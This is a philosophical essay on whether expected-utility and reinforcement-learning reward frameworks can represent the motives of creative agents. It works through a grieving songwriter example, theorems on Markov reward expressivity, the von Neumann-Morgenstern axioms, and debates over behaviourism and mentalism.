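# Can Optimisation Model the Motives of Creative Agents?

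## What is the question, and what would count as a limit?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will happen, and usually recommends the option with the highest expected utility. Reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science, describes an agent as learning to collect as much reward as it can. Researchers have applied one or both frameworks to shoppers, voters, rats in mazes and computer programs. Creative work is a harder case because people who write or paint often seem to want something other than a payoff, and some of them endure a good deal of misery along the way. It is an open question whether optimisation can describe motives like theirs, and it is not obvious what would count as failing to describe them.

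Suppose a songwriter is writing a song about her brother's death. Writing it is painful, but she has turned down better-paid work composing music for advertisements to go on with the song. She would refuse a drug that dulled her grief. She does not know what the song will say. She has a few lines, a tune she keeps going back to, and a sense that most of what she has tried so far is wrong. If a friend asked why she was writing it, she might say it was for her brother, and find it hard to add much.

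Her refusal of the money is the least puzzling part, since we needn't assume she wants only money. Her refusal of the drug is hard to explain if people act in order to feel better. Her not knowing what the song will say is a problem for any theory on which she ranks the possible results and then tries to get the best one.

### What makes her a creative agent

Most psychologists who define creativity use what they call the standard definition: a creative product is original and effective, where "effective" means valuable, useful or suited to the task. Originality alone would include too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (Paul and Stokes, 2023) notes that many readers find the same thought in Kant, who required works of genius to be exemplary as well as original because there can be "original nonsense". The product need only be new to its maker. Newton and Leibniz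 developed calculus independently, so the work of both was creative regardless of who came first.

Philosophers dispute the other half of the definition. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird imagine an elaborate torture device that kills its victims too quickly to torture them, and maintain that it could be creative but no good for anything. The songwriter's case raises a milder difficulty, since it is hard to say what her song should be effective at before she has found out what it is for.

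Many philosophers add that a creative product must come from an agent who means to make it. *Creativity Reconsidered*, a preprint by Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026), calls this the Intentional Agency Condition and defines intentional agency as acting on goals that the agent consciously represents and desires. In one of the strongest examples supporting the condition, from the philosopher Berys Gaut, someone walking through a studio knocks over some paints, which spill onto a canvas and happen to form a beautiful and original picture. The picture is new and valuable, but the person who spilled the paint has not been creative. A common explanation is that "creative" is a word of praise, and people do not earn praise for accidents. Paul and Stokes's *Attributing Creativity* defends the more general view that nothing counts as creative unless the right sort of process produced it. The psychologist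 Mark Runco regards intentionality and authenticity as the most useful additions for telling human creativity from the artificial kind. *Creativity Reconsidered* argues for dropping the condition altogether. That dispute mainly concerns machines, as did the musician Nick Cave's 2023 letter objecting to songs by a chatbot that cannot suffer.

The songwriter is a creative agent on either view, provided the song has some value, because she didn't make it by accident. But Gaut also argues that someone who acts creatively cannot be following an exact plan, and so must begin partly ignorant of the end, the means, or both. If he is right about both goals and ignorance, the songwriter must be aiming at something without yet knowing exactly what it is or how to reach it. Having a goal fits a theory of optimisation very well, but the ignorance may not, or at least it needs some explaining.

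### Utility, reward and the rest of the vocabulary

A preference relation ranks outcomes, or gambles over outcomes, as better, worse or equal. A utility function gives each outcome a number so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states a theorem that, for a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the ranking is complete and transitive. A ranking is complete if the agent can compare any two options. It is transitive if, whenever C is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as A, C is at least as good as A.

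Rankings are enough when the agent knows what each choice will bring. The songwriter does not. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that the song will come together, and suppose these are her utilities:

| | Song comes together | Song does not | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go on with the song | 200 | 20 | 110 |
| Take the advertising work | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The expected utility of an act is the sum, over the possible states of the world, of the probability of each state times the utility of what the act brings about in it:

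EU(A) = p(S₁) · u(O₁) + p(S₂) · u(O₂) + …

For the song this is 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, against a guaranteed 100 for the advertisements, so under the theory she should go on. The figures come from Thoma's *Decision Theory*, where they apply to a choice between a year on a boat that may not be seaworthy and a year at home.

The numbers describe how she would gamble, not amounts of anything. Giving the advertising work 100, when the finished song has 200 and the failed song 20, means that she would be indifferent between the advertising work and the song if the song had a four in nine chance of coming together. Subtracting 20 from every number and dividing by 180 gives a scale from 0 to 1, with the advertising work at 4/9, and leaves all her choices the same. So the numbers don't measure how much anything matters to her in absolute terms. Two people may have all the same preferences, including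 those over gambles, even though one is delighted by the top option and the other considers it only the least bad.

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives or computes a number, called a reward, for each step of its experience. A policy is a rule that specifies what the agent does in each situation, such as working on a song every morning unless the rent is due. The agent's task is to find a policy with a high expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that all goals and purposes can be thought of in this way. Reward in this sense is neither payment nor pleasure, so a programmer could assign a high reward to an hour of painful, unpaid writing. Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward of 7 means nothing until something connects it with preferences about how to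 behave.

An optimiser is a system that selects actions or designs because they score highest on some measure. Someone whose choices merely happen to score highest is not an optimiser.

### Three claims about her motive

Someone who says that optimisation can model the songwriter's motive, meaning the psychological state that explains why she acts, may be claiming any of the following:

1. A utility function fits her behaviour.
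2. Maximising is what goes on in her mind.
3. A system built by optimisation can predict or understand her.

People slide between these, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The most modest claim is that a utility function fits. Thoma describes expected utility theory as requiring agents to maximise expected utility or to act as if they did, and fit requires only the second. Many economists go further and treat preferences as nothing more than choices or dispositions to choose. On that reading completeness is guaranteed, because the songwriter will do one thing or another whether or not she has an opinion about which is better. Most philosophers take preference to be a judgment that explains the choice. On that view her preferences may be incomplete, because she may have no opinion about how the song compares in value with a year's rent, even though she will end up with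 one or the other.

Her choices would fit no utility function if they ran in a circle. Suppose she picks the song over the advertising work, the advertising work over a holiday, and the holiday over the song. The song would then need a higher number than itself. Decision theorists commonly argue that such a circle is also irrational, because a dealer could trade her round it, charge her a small sum for the last swap, and leave her where she began with less money. But a modeller can remove the circle by counting "the song, when the alternative is advertising" and "the song, when the alternative is a holiday" as two outcomes. Thoma reports the worry that this move is always available, in which case fitting a utility function rules out very little. The philosopher John Broome's remedy is to treat preferences between certain outcomes as irrational, however finely the outcomes are described. Without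 some restriction of that sort, the claim that her behaviour fits a utility function is close to empty and does little to support the case for optimisation.

The claim that maximising goes on in the songwriter's mind is much stronger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* distinguishes expected utility as a description of how people decide from expected utility as a tool that predicts their choices but may misdescribe how they think. The tool also makes faulty predictions in many real situations. Thoma points out that an act can be rational by the theory's standard even if the agent never used the theory to choose it. The songwriter could therefore choose as the table recommends without weighing anything. Whether she weighed her options is a question about her psychology, and figures that match her choices don't settle it. Thoma does allow that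 reading an agent as a maximiser may reveal her motives and so explain what she did. Much of the interest in these models rests on that hope, and whether it is justified for someone like the songwriter is a large part of what is in dispute.

The claim about systems concerns the observer's tool, which need not resemble the songwriter's mind. Engineers train a language model by adjusting it to reduce its errors in predicting text. This is optimisation, but it does not follow that the people who wrote the text were optimising anything. Similarly, a computer fitted to past tides can forecast them, but this does not show that the tides maximise anything. So such a system might predict the songwriter well even if no utility function fits her. The phrase "predict or understand" also covers two achievements, since guessing which line she will cross out tomorrow is different from understanding what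 was wrong with it.

### Three possible limits

One way optimisation could fall short is if the motive cannot be written as a reward at all. This is the most tractable possibility because a proof can settle it, though only for a given kind of reward. A Markov reward, for example, depends only on the latest step. Suppose the songwriter cares that she wrote the song without dulling her grief. A reward based only on the finished song will be the same whether or not she took the drug last month. A modeller can fix this by including the history in the description of the step, or by using a reward that also depends on earlier steps. A limit of this kind therefore depends on both the motive and the format of the reward, and anyone who claims to have found one should name the format.

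Another possibility is that the motive can be written down but nobody can infer it from what she does. Her reason for turning down the advertising work might have been loyalty to her brother, guilt, contempt for advertisements, or the hope that a serious record would make her name. More observations would help. Psychologists use reward devaluation to test whether a rat is pursuing a goal or following a habit, and Abel and Ho give the example of moving the water in a maze to a new place. If a rat with only a little training stops going to where the water used to be, the experimenters take this as evidence of a goal. The offer of the drug is a similar test. Someone who was writing only to dull the pain would have every reason to accept, so her refusal is evidence against that motive, though it does not help distinguish between loyalty and guilt.

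Some uncertainty of this sort is harmless. We cannot tell from her behaviour whether her utilities run from 20 to 200 or from 0 to 1, because the scale is not a fact about her. The uncertainty matters when two motives that really differ would lead to the same choices in every case that anyone could arrange. A utility function would then fit her choices perfectly well, but we still could not infer her motive from them.

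The hardest possibility to assess is that writing the motive down leaves out what makes it hers. Imagine a second writer, hired to finish the song, who never met the brother and whose professional pride leads him to rank every outcome just as she does. The same utility function then represents both writers' preferences, though their motives are very different, so it may have missed hers. A defender of optimisation can reply that the outcomes were described too coarsely, and that she wants a song for her brother, made by his sister, out of her grief. Decision theory permits this finer description. The philosopher James Joyce's rule is that a description of an outcome should include every circumstance that would affect the agent's preference.

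The reply works, but the words "for her brother" and "out of her grief" now provide most of the explanation. The number attached to them measures only how she would trade that outcome against others. Whether this is a limit depends on the model's purpose. Every model leaves things out, and what this one omits may not matter for forecasting whether she will take the next advertising job. But if the purpose is to explain why she is writing the song, the description already does that without the number.

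## Which preferences can a reward function express?

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as the maximisation of expected total reward. Sutton stated this informally, so proving or refuting it requires first deciding what a goal is and when a reward expresses one. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) settles both questions and identifies exactly which goals satisfy the hypothesis.

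They treat a goal as a preference relation over histories. A history is a finite sequence of steps, and at each step the agent observes something and does something. The songwriter's history might include every morning's work on the song, with the lines she crossed out, and end with the recording. The relation also ranks lotteries over histories, since she can't be sure where her choices will lead. One policy is better than another if, from some point onwards, the histories it leads to are always preferable. A reward expresses the goal if ranking policies by expected total reward gives the same order.

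This setting allows for a wide range of preferences about creative work. The ranking covers how she made the song as well as how it turned out, so it can reflect her refusal of the drug that would dull her grief.

### Four axioms about gambles

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a preference relation over lotteries obeys four axioms exactly when some utility function represents it, in the sense that better lotteries have higher expected utility. Two of them, completeness and transitivity, are the conditions that a ranking of sure outcomes already had to meet, extended to lotteries. The other two concern mixtures of any lotteries A, B and C:

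- Independence: A is at least as good as B exactly when a gamble between A and C is at least as good as a gamble between B and C at the same odds.
- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then at some odds a gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

An artist could have preferences that break any of the four.

Suppose the songwriter has two drafts, one blunt about her brother's death and one that barely mentions it, and she thinks neither is better. If she considers them equally good, fixing a clumsy rhyme in the blunt draft should make her prefer it. If she still thinks neither is better, she neither preferred one draft nor considered them equally good, so her preferences are incomplete. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) cites the philosopher Ruth Chang on values that resist comparison, and points out that expressing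 a goal as a reward rules out such incomplete preferences. Each draft gets a number, so either one scores higher or they tie. A set of utility functions would represent the songwriter more faithfully, if one draft counts as better only when every function in the set ranks it higher. But when the functions disagree, the set does not determine which draft an optimiser should pick.

Transitivity can fail when differences are too small to notice. A pianist may hear no difference between each tempo on a long scale and the next, slightly faster one, and so be indifferent between them, yet much prefer the slow end of the scale to the fast end. This looks more like a limit of her hearing than a feature of her taste, so a modeller could reasonably treat her preferences as transitive.

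Continuity fails if there is something the songwriter would not risk at any odds. Suppose she has her brother's private letters, and she prefers writing a great song to writing a decent one, and either to seeing the letters published. Continuity requires that some gamble between the great song and the published letters be exactly as good to her as the decent song. If she would refuse even a one in a billion chance of publication, there is no such gamble. Decision theorists call a ranking like hers lexicographic, because dictionaries order words in the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match. But such a ranking is easier to claim than to act on. If she keeps the letters in a desk because a bank vault would be a nuisance, she is already accepting a small extra risk for a small convenience, and giving publication a very large negative utility might describe her preferences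 well enough.

The independence axiom constrains preferences between options that involve chance. Suppose a choreographer has two endings for a dance about accidents. She considers them equally good, but would rather toss a coin between them than choose, because she cares how the ending came about. Her preference violates independence, which implies that a toss between two equally good endings is exactly as good as either one. This is easy to fix if the history includes the toss as a step, because "this ending, after a toss" and "this ending, chosen" are then different histories, and she can rank them as she likes. The axiom has a serious problem only if she cares about chances that the history doesn't record.

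The best-known evidence against independence, the Allais paradox, concerns gambles over money. Many people prefer a sure million dollars to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of five million, an 89 per cent chance of one million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Yet many of the same people prefer a 10 per cent chance of five million to an 11 per cent chance of one million. The second choice is the same as the first, except that both options have an 89 per cent chance of nothing in place of an 89 per cent chance of one million. Independence implies that this change should not affect which option a person prefers.

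### From a utility to a reward

If the songwriter's preferences obey all four axioms, she has a utility function u over histories, and a reward follows immediately. Let h be the history so far, t the next step, and h·t the history with that step added. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for the step as the change in utility it brings:

r(t;h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

When these changes in utility are added up over a whole history, the intermediate terms cancel. The first reward is u(t₁) minus the utility of the empty history, the second is u(t₁·t₂) − u(t₁), and so on, so the total is the utility of the complete history minus a constant. An agent that maximises the expected total therefore maximises expected utility. With this kind of reward, the hypothesis follows from the four axioms alone.

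The drawback of r(t;h) is that the reward can depend on the whole history h. The songwriter might need to know everything that came before the line she has just written to work out its reward, and an agent with limited memory may be unable to do this. Learning is also hard, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, so an agent will rarely meet the same one twice. This is a large part of why reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

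For a Markov reward the four axioms are not enough, and Bowling and colleagues add a fifth, which they call temporal γ-indifference. It concerns what happens when the same step t comes before either of two lotteries over histories, A and B. Write t·A for A with t in front of it, and ~ for "exactly as good as". Each step t has a number γ(t) from 0 to 1 such that, for every A and B:

[1/(1+γ(t))] (t·A) + [γ(t)/(1+γ(t))] B ~ [1/(1+γ(t))] (t·B) + [γ(t)/(1+γ(t))] A

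The fractions are probabilities. The axiom is easier to read when γ(t) is 1, because they are then all one half. Suppose t is a tedious train journey, A is a wonderful evening at the theatre, and B is a dull one. A coin toss will decide which evening you get, and the journey will come before only one of them. The axiom requires you not to mind whether the journey comes before the wonderful evening or the dull one.

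In terms of utilities, the axiom comes to this:

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)]

Putting a step in front of two histories can shrink the difference between them, but it can't reverse it, and it has to shrink every such difference in the same proportion. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences obey all five axioms exactly when there is a utility function of the form

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

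Here t is the first step, h is the rest of the history, and u(t·h) is the utility of the whole history. The empty history has utility 0. The reward r(t) depends only on the step itself, and the discount γ(t) is the weight on everything after that step. For a history of three steps, the formula gives r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃).

One half of the proof is short. In the equation for differences, let A be h and let B be the empty history. Since the empty history has utility 0, the equation becomes u(t·h) − u(t) = γ(t)u(h). Defining the reward for the step as u(t) gives the formula.

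Now consider a composer who prefers a light ending after a dark opening, but a dark ending after a light opening. Since γ(t) is never negative, her first preference requires the light ending to have higher utility by itself than the dark one, and her second requires the opposite, so no Markov reward can express both. If she were instead indifferent between the endings after a light opening, we could set γ to 0 for light openings, but then nothing that came after a light opening would matter to her.

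### Two panels that must match

The smallest case of this problem has two steps. A painter is making two panels, each of which can be solemn or playful, and she wants them to match. Can we give her a separate reward for each panel so that the two matching pairs rank above the two mixed ones?

Let a solemn first panel earn a and a playful first panel b. Let a solemn second panel earn c and a playful second panel d. The totals are:

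| First panel | Second panel | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Solemn | Solemn | a + c |
| Playful | Playful | b + d |
| Solemn | Playful | a + d |
| Playful | Solemn | b + c |

The totals for the two matching pairs add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the totals for the two mixed pairs. If both matching pairs had higher totals than both mixed pairs, the first sum would be larger than the second, so no choice of a, b, c and d can represent her preferences. For instance, if each solemn panel earns 1 and each playful panel earns 0, the solemn pair gets 2, each mixed pair gets 1, and the playful pair gets 0, which is less than the pairs she dislikes.

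Discounting the second panel's reward does not let a reward function express both preferences, even if the discount depends on the first panel. Two solemn panels beat solemn followed by playful only if c is greater than d, and two playful panels beat playful followed by solemn only if d is greater than c. Multiplying c and d by the same positive weight does not change which is greater, and a weight of zero makes the pairs tie.

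But a reward for the second panel that can depend on the first gives her the totals she wanted. The first panel earns 0, and the second earns 1 if it matches the first and 0 if it doesn't, so both matching pairs total 1 and both mixed pairs total 0. This is r(t;h) = u(h·t) − u(h) again, with a utility of 1 for a matching pair and 0 for everything else, including a first panel alone. It requires remembering only whether the first panel was solemn, and may not require even that if the first panel is hanging in the studio while she paints the second. What she observes at the second step then includes the first panel, so a reward that depends only on that step can compare the two. The proof rules out a Markov reward only when the description of the second step leaves out the first panel.

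### How much the missing memory rules out

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied the same difficulty more generally. In their setup, Alice has a task in mind and can convey it to Bob, a learning agent, only by choosing rewards. Her task might be a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, or a partial ranking of histories of a given length. For each kind, the paper proves that there are tasks no Markov reward can express in some environments. In one example, Bob faces two situations and must take a different action in each. Any reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal also makes the two policies that repeat an action optimal. This is the painter's problem, except that the choices must differ rather than match. In another example, a robot on a grid must always move in the same direction, but any direction will do.

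Whether a reward function can express a preference sometimes depends on how strictly we read "acceptable". Suppose a patron will take any pair of panels except two playful ones. Let a and b be the rewards for a solemn and a playful first panel, and c and d the rewards for a solemn and a playful second panel. If he wants the three acceptable pairs to earn the same, then a + c, a + d and b + c must be equal. That makes c equal to d and a equal to b, so the playful pair earns the same too. If he lets the acceptable pairs earn different amounts, he can give 1 for each solemn panel and 0 for each playful one, which puts all three above the playful pair. Abel and colleagues consider both standards and find many cases in which only the looser one can be met.

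They also estimated how often a suitable reward exists by drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting of their experiment, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the policies in a set became less alike. Inexpressible tasks therefore occur outside contrived examples too. But people's goals are not random sets of policies, so we can't infer from the experiment what share of artists' goals a reward function would fail to express.

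There are several ways to supply the memory. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) includes a version of the two-situation case in which Markov rewards fail but reward machines and linear temporal logic succeed. A reward machine has a finite number of internal settings, and events change the setting, which changes the rewards. Linear temporal logic is a notation for conditions such as "this eventually happens" or "that never happens". Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, suggest adding more of the past to the description of the current state, as the panel on the studio wall does.

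One could also use several rewards at once. Miura's *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that, for any set of deterministic policies, some multidimensional Markov reward can pick it out. The painter needs only two scores. One adds 1 for a solemn first panel and subtracts 1 for a solemn second, and the other does the reverse. If both totals must be at least 0, only matching pairs pass. However, if the requirement applies to expected totals, a coin toss between the two mismatched pairs also passes, because its expected totals are both 0. This breaks independence, since randomising between two unacceptable options has produced an acceptable one. Bowling and colleagues find that tasks that set a minimum for a second expected reward can violate independence and continuity for similar reasons.

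A Markov reward can still capture an interest in how a work came to be made. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove theorems about preferences of differing strictness. The strictest depend only on where the agent starts and finishes, so the utility of a history is the value of its last state minus the value of its first. They give chess and freestyle swimming as examples, and contrast them with gymnastics and figure skating, where how the athlete performs matters. Less strict preferences yield an ordinary sum of rewards. Still less strict preferences, which allow an agent to forget the past when comparing futures, yield a reward plus a multiplier on whatever follows, much as in the theorem of Bowling and colleagues.

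The songwriter's refusal of the drug is a case like figure skating, and a Markov reward can handle it by subtracting a large number at the step where she takes the drug. It would have trouble if she found the drug acceptable only for a song about numbness, because the value of that step would then depend on another step. So a Markov reward can express a concern with the process if that concern is about particular steps, but it has difficulty if the concern is about how the steps fit together.

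### Several aims and one number

In "Reward is enough" (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton made the bolder proposal that we can understand intelligence and all its associated abilities as serving the maximisation of reward. They argued, for example, that a kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness would need perception to tell clean utensils from dirty ones, and social intelligence to encourage children to make less mess. Glukhov (2022), in "Reward is not enough", replied that the robot could also maximise cleanliness by destroying the utensils and the family. This objection applies to a badly chosen reward and leaves open whether a better one exists.

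In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) objected to using a single number as the reward. Silver and his co-authors had said that one reward can represent a weighted combination of several objectives. Vamplew and colleagues replied that weighted combinations miss some good compromises. Suppose the songwriter could finish any one of three songs, which score 10 and 0, 0 and 10, or 4 and 4 for candour and melody. For any weights that add up to 1, at least one of the lopsided songs scores 5 or more, while the balanced song scores 4. Someone who judged songs by their weaker side would choose the balanced song, which no weighting would select.

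This shows that weighted sums are inadequate, but a single number can still work if it is the lower of the two scores. That becomes harder when candour and melody build up over many steps, because the lower of the two running totals is not a sum of rewards for each step, and the agent would need to track both totals. Lexicographic preferences are the stronger example for Vamplew and colleagues, because they violate continuity, which more memory can't fix. Vamplew and colleagues also argue that animals have several objectives that no single signal could combine, because pain needs an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours. I don't think this follows, since a single signal could weight pain heavily now and hunger more heavily as the hours pass.

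The two sides also disagree about whether maximising one reward or several is the more general problem. Silver and his co-authors treat learning with several objectives as a special case, and expect a solution for maximising one reward to cover it. Vamplew and colleagues reply that one reward is the special case, since a system built for any number of rewards can also handle one.

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) consider an agent that has several Markov rewards and a rule for ranking policies by their expected totals. They prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce the ranking only if a weighted sum of the original rewards does. Outside degenerate cases, a single Markov reward therefore cannot reproduce rules that give one reward strict priority over another, judge a policy by its lowest expected total, or maximise one reward while requiring a minimum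 for another. Judging by the lowest expected total also violates independence. The two lopsided songs each have a lowest score of 0, but a coin toss between them has an expected score of 5 for both candour and melody, so the rule ranks the toss above either song.

They require the reward function to rank every policy correctly because requiring it only to pick out the best one is too easy to satisfy. If a goal is just one fixed way of behaving, we can always reward the agent for behaving that way. But in a complicated environment an agent will seldom find the best policy, so it matters how the reward ranks the imperfect ones.

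Skalse and Abate's results on risk are closer to the problem with the panels. A cautious agent might prefer a sure total of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble has an expected total of 5.5. Economists usually model this by applying a function that flattens out, such as a square root, to the total and then taking the expectation. Skalse and Abate prove that, if a fixed discount is at least 0.5, no Markov reward has totals that match such a function across all possible histories. Whether a gamble is worth taking may depend on what the agent already has. A novelist who has written two admired books might attempt something strange that she would have avoided without them. Her preferences can satisfy all four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, and a suitable reward exists if the description of each step includes her record so far.

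Another kind of caution penalises variance, a measure of how widely the totals spread. Bowling and colleagues discuss an example that they say violates their fifth axiom, and they propose a richer description of the state as the remedy. But a large enough penalty violates independence too. Suppose an agent scores a gamble by its average total minus twice its variance. A sure 0 scores 0, a sure 1 scores 1, and an even chance of either scores 0.5 − 2 × 0.25, which is 0. The agent is then indifferent between a sure 0 and a gamble that might do better and can't do worse. With more memory in the state, a reward function may reproduce the agent's best behaviour here, but no expected utility can represent its whole ranking.

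Skalse and Abate's third class of tasks concerns what an agent could do, whether or not it does it. Their example is the instruction to always be able to return to the starting state. A painter might want to be able to scrape the canvas back at every stage, though she hopes never to do it. For any one environment, a modeller can list the stages at which she can still scrape it back and penalise the rest. The list for oils will differ from the list for watercolours, and Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward on the same states and actions works in every environment, unless the reference to possibility made no difference to the task. They consider this a serious limitation because reinforcement learning is supposed to work in environments that the designer doesn't fully understand. The limitation matters less when describing a painter who knows her materials, since "I can still undo this"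 may be part of what she observes.

Skalse and Abate point out that learning algorithms already exist for many of these tasks, including those that involve strict priorities, constraints and some kinds of risk. A system can therefore optimise some goals that a Markov reward cannot express.

### Rewards as a language for goals

Abel and Ho explain these results with a distinction from linguistics between the form of an expression and its meaning. On their account, a reward function is a form and its meaning is a ranking of policies, so two reward functions, like two sentences, can have the same meaning. Their example is a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours and sets herself the smaller goal of beating yesterday's time. If she rewards herself for improving and doesn't penalise herself for slipping back, her best plan is to keep slowing down and speeding up again. The right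 penalty makes the smaller goal harmless. A writer who rewarded herself only for improving her draft would have the same reason to keep spoiling and repairing it.

Asking what a reward can express is then like asking what can be said in a language. Abel and Ho list about a dozen languages for goals, several of which can express more than a Markov reward can. They include strict priorities, temporal logic, "satisficing" (looking for something good enough) and computer programs that produce rewards. Markov rewards remain popular partly because they are easy to compute with. They suit dynamic programming, which calculates the value of a choice from the values of the situations it leads to. According to Abel and Ho's table, strict priorities do not.

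It is less clear whether goals should be defined as preferences. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan had called preferences just another language for describing goals, and expected there to be others. Abel and Ho now speculate that any account of goals that relates to experience will reduce to some kind of preference relation. This could be true even of the songwriter with two incomparable drafts, because a preference relation need not be complete. Even then, a single reward might not be able to express her goal.

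### Missing memory and rejected axioms

The failures fall into two groups, according to whether a richer description of the step would cure them:

| Preference | Source of the failure | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| The panels must match, or a light ending needs a dark opening | The reward leaves out the relevant past | Include it in the step |
| Risk is acceptable after earlier success | The reward leaves out the record so far | Include it in the step |
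| She must always be able to undo her work | The reward leaves out what is possible | Include it, separately for each environment |
| Neither draft is better and they are not equal | Completeness fails | A set of utility functions, but no single reward |
| No chance of publishing the letters is acceptable | Continuity fails | Several rewards in strict order |
| A coin toss is better than either ending | Independence fails | Include the toss, if it leaves a trace |

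Neither group of preferences is unique to creative agents. Anyone buying a pair of shoes wants the second to match the first. People without artistic ambitions also make the choices in the Allais paradox and find it hard to compare careers, friends or places to live. Creative work probably makes the missing memory more noticeable, because the value of a line in a song usually depends on the lines around it. Separate rewards for each line would therefore be a poor way to describe almost any song. But this is an objection to one format of reward function, and a reward with enough memory avoids it.

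The rejected axioms are a more serious problem for a single reward, and I think incompleteness is the worst of them for someone like the songwriter. Refusing to risk the letters at any odds may turn out to be a strong but finite aversion, and the history can include the choreographer's coin. But no similar redescription would make one of the songwriter's two drafts better than the other, unless she changed her mind about them. The theorems also assume that a ranking of histories already exists, and completeness requires it to cover every song she could write, including those she has not yet imagined.

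## Does a utility function that fits the behaviour explain the motive?

A reward function that only has to fit someone's behaviour is very easy to find. For any policy that always picks the same action in the same situation, the function can give the agent +1 for each step that follows the policy and −1 for each step that doesn't. Following the policy then yields more reward than any alternative, so the behaviour is optimal.

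Suppose the songwriter's policy is to write every morning, turn down advertising work and refuse a drug that would dull her grief. A utility function fits this behaviour if it assigns +1 to each morning she follows the policy and −1 to each morning she doesn't. Following it for 100 mornings gives a total of 100, and spending one of those mornings on an advertisement would reduce the total to 98. We can construct a utility function in the same way for a neighbour who accepts every advertising job he can get, or for a stone, by assigning +1 to every second it stays where it is.

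We learn nothing about her from this reward function, because we had to know what she does to write it. Bowling and colleagues similarly worry that if we define goals by behaviour, pursuing a goal may amount to carrying out a policy or putting that policy in another form. We also can't use the function to predict what she will do in new cases. If her landlord offers a free month's rent for a jingle, we have to find out what she would do before we can assign +1 to it.

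Other reward functions are more informative. A reward of 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 for everything else is much shorter than a list of the turns a mouse takes in every maze, and it predicts where the mouse will go when the cheese moves. A reward function for the songwriter might be just as short and predictive. Whether it would also describe her motive depends on what a utility or a reward is supposed to be.

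### A summary of choices or a state of mind

*Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2016) distinguishes two views of the preferences and beliefs that economists attribute to people. Behaviourists hold that these only redescribe what people do, while mentalists hold that they are real states that, like electrons, nobody can see. In the paper's example, Franz leaves his office for Starbucks because he wants coffee and believes that Starbucks has some and his office doesn't. A mentalist takes his desire and beliefs to be facts about him that explain his walk, whereas a behaviourist takes them to be a compact record of when he goes to Starbucks.

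The economists Gul and Pesendorfer defended a strong form of behaviourism in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2005). As Dietrich and List summarise it, economists should aim to represent people's choices, ideally as the maximisation of something, and should test their theories only against those choices, so two theories that imply the same choices are the same theory. Suppose the theory that the songwriter writes out of loyalty to her brother implies the same choices in every case as the theory that she writes out of guilt. On this view, an economist has no reason to distinguish the two.

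Dietrich and List object that a theory can be about more than the evidence for it. Archaeologists, for example, use pots and pans as evidence for theories about ancient societies. Dietrich and List also see no reason to limit the evidence to choices. Scientists in other fields have repeatedly found ways to observe what their predecessors could only guess at, and economists could likewise use what people say about themselves or measurements of their brains. They still think economists should explain choices at the level of the mind, which they regard as a higher level of description than the brain, rather than replace preferences with neurons.

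One defence of Gul and Pesendorfer is that economists may not need to know about motives. Even a critical post on Econlib (2006) grants that results in one field can't contradict results in an entirely unrelated one, just as no study of cats could refute a theorem about prime numbers. But this defence makes behaviourism useless for explaining why the songwriter chose the song. If "the song has the highest utility" means only that she would choose it, its utility can't be the reason she did. A consistent behaviourist therefore makes no claim about her motive. A mentalist's claim about it needs more evidence than the fit between the function and her choices.

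Even inferring a preference from a choice requires some knowledge of what the chooser believes. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences, so a choice alone reveals neither. Suppose the songwriter turns down an advertising job because she wrongly thinks she would have to move to another city. Her refusal does not show that she prefers the song to the job actually on offer.

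Representation theorems, such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, can make utilities look better founded than they are. The philosophers Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg argue in "Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory" (2011) that such theorems cannot establish what people's utilities are. Real people often break the axioms, and the theorem then does not apply to them. If someone does obey the axioms, the theorem shows that a representation fits, but not that it is the only one or that anything in the person's head corresponds to it.

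The songwriter's choice illustrates this. The advertisements have a utility of 100, and the song is an even gamble between 200 if she finishes it and 20 if she fails. If we replace each utility u with 10^(u/100), the advertisements are worth 10, the finished song 100 and the failed song about 1.6. Suppose she now evaluates a gamble by raising each value to the power of its probability and multiplying the results. The gamble on the song is then worth √(100 × 1.6), or about 12.6, and the advertisements are still worth 10. She ranks these options, and every other gamble, exactly as before. This is more than a change of scale, because she combines the values by a different rule. A psychologist could not tell from her choices which rule she uses.

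### Manners, promises and the last apple

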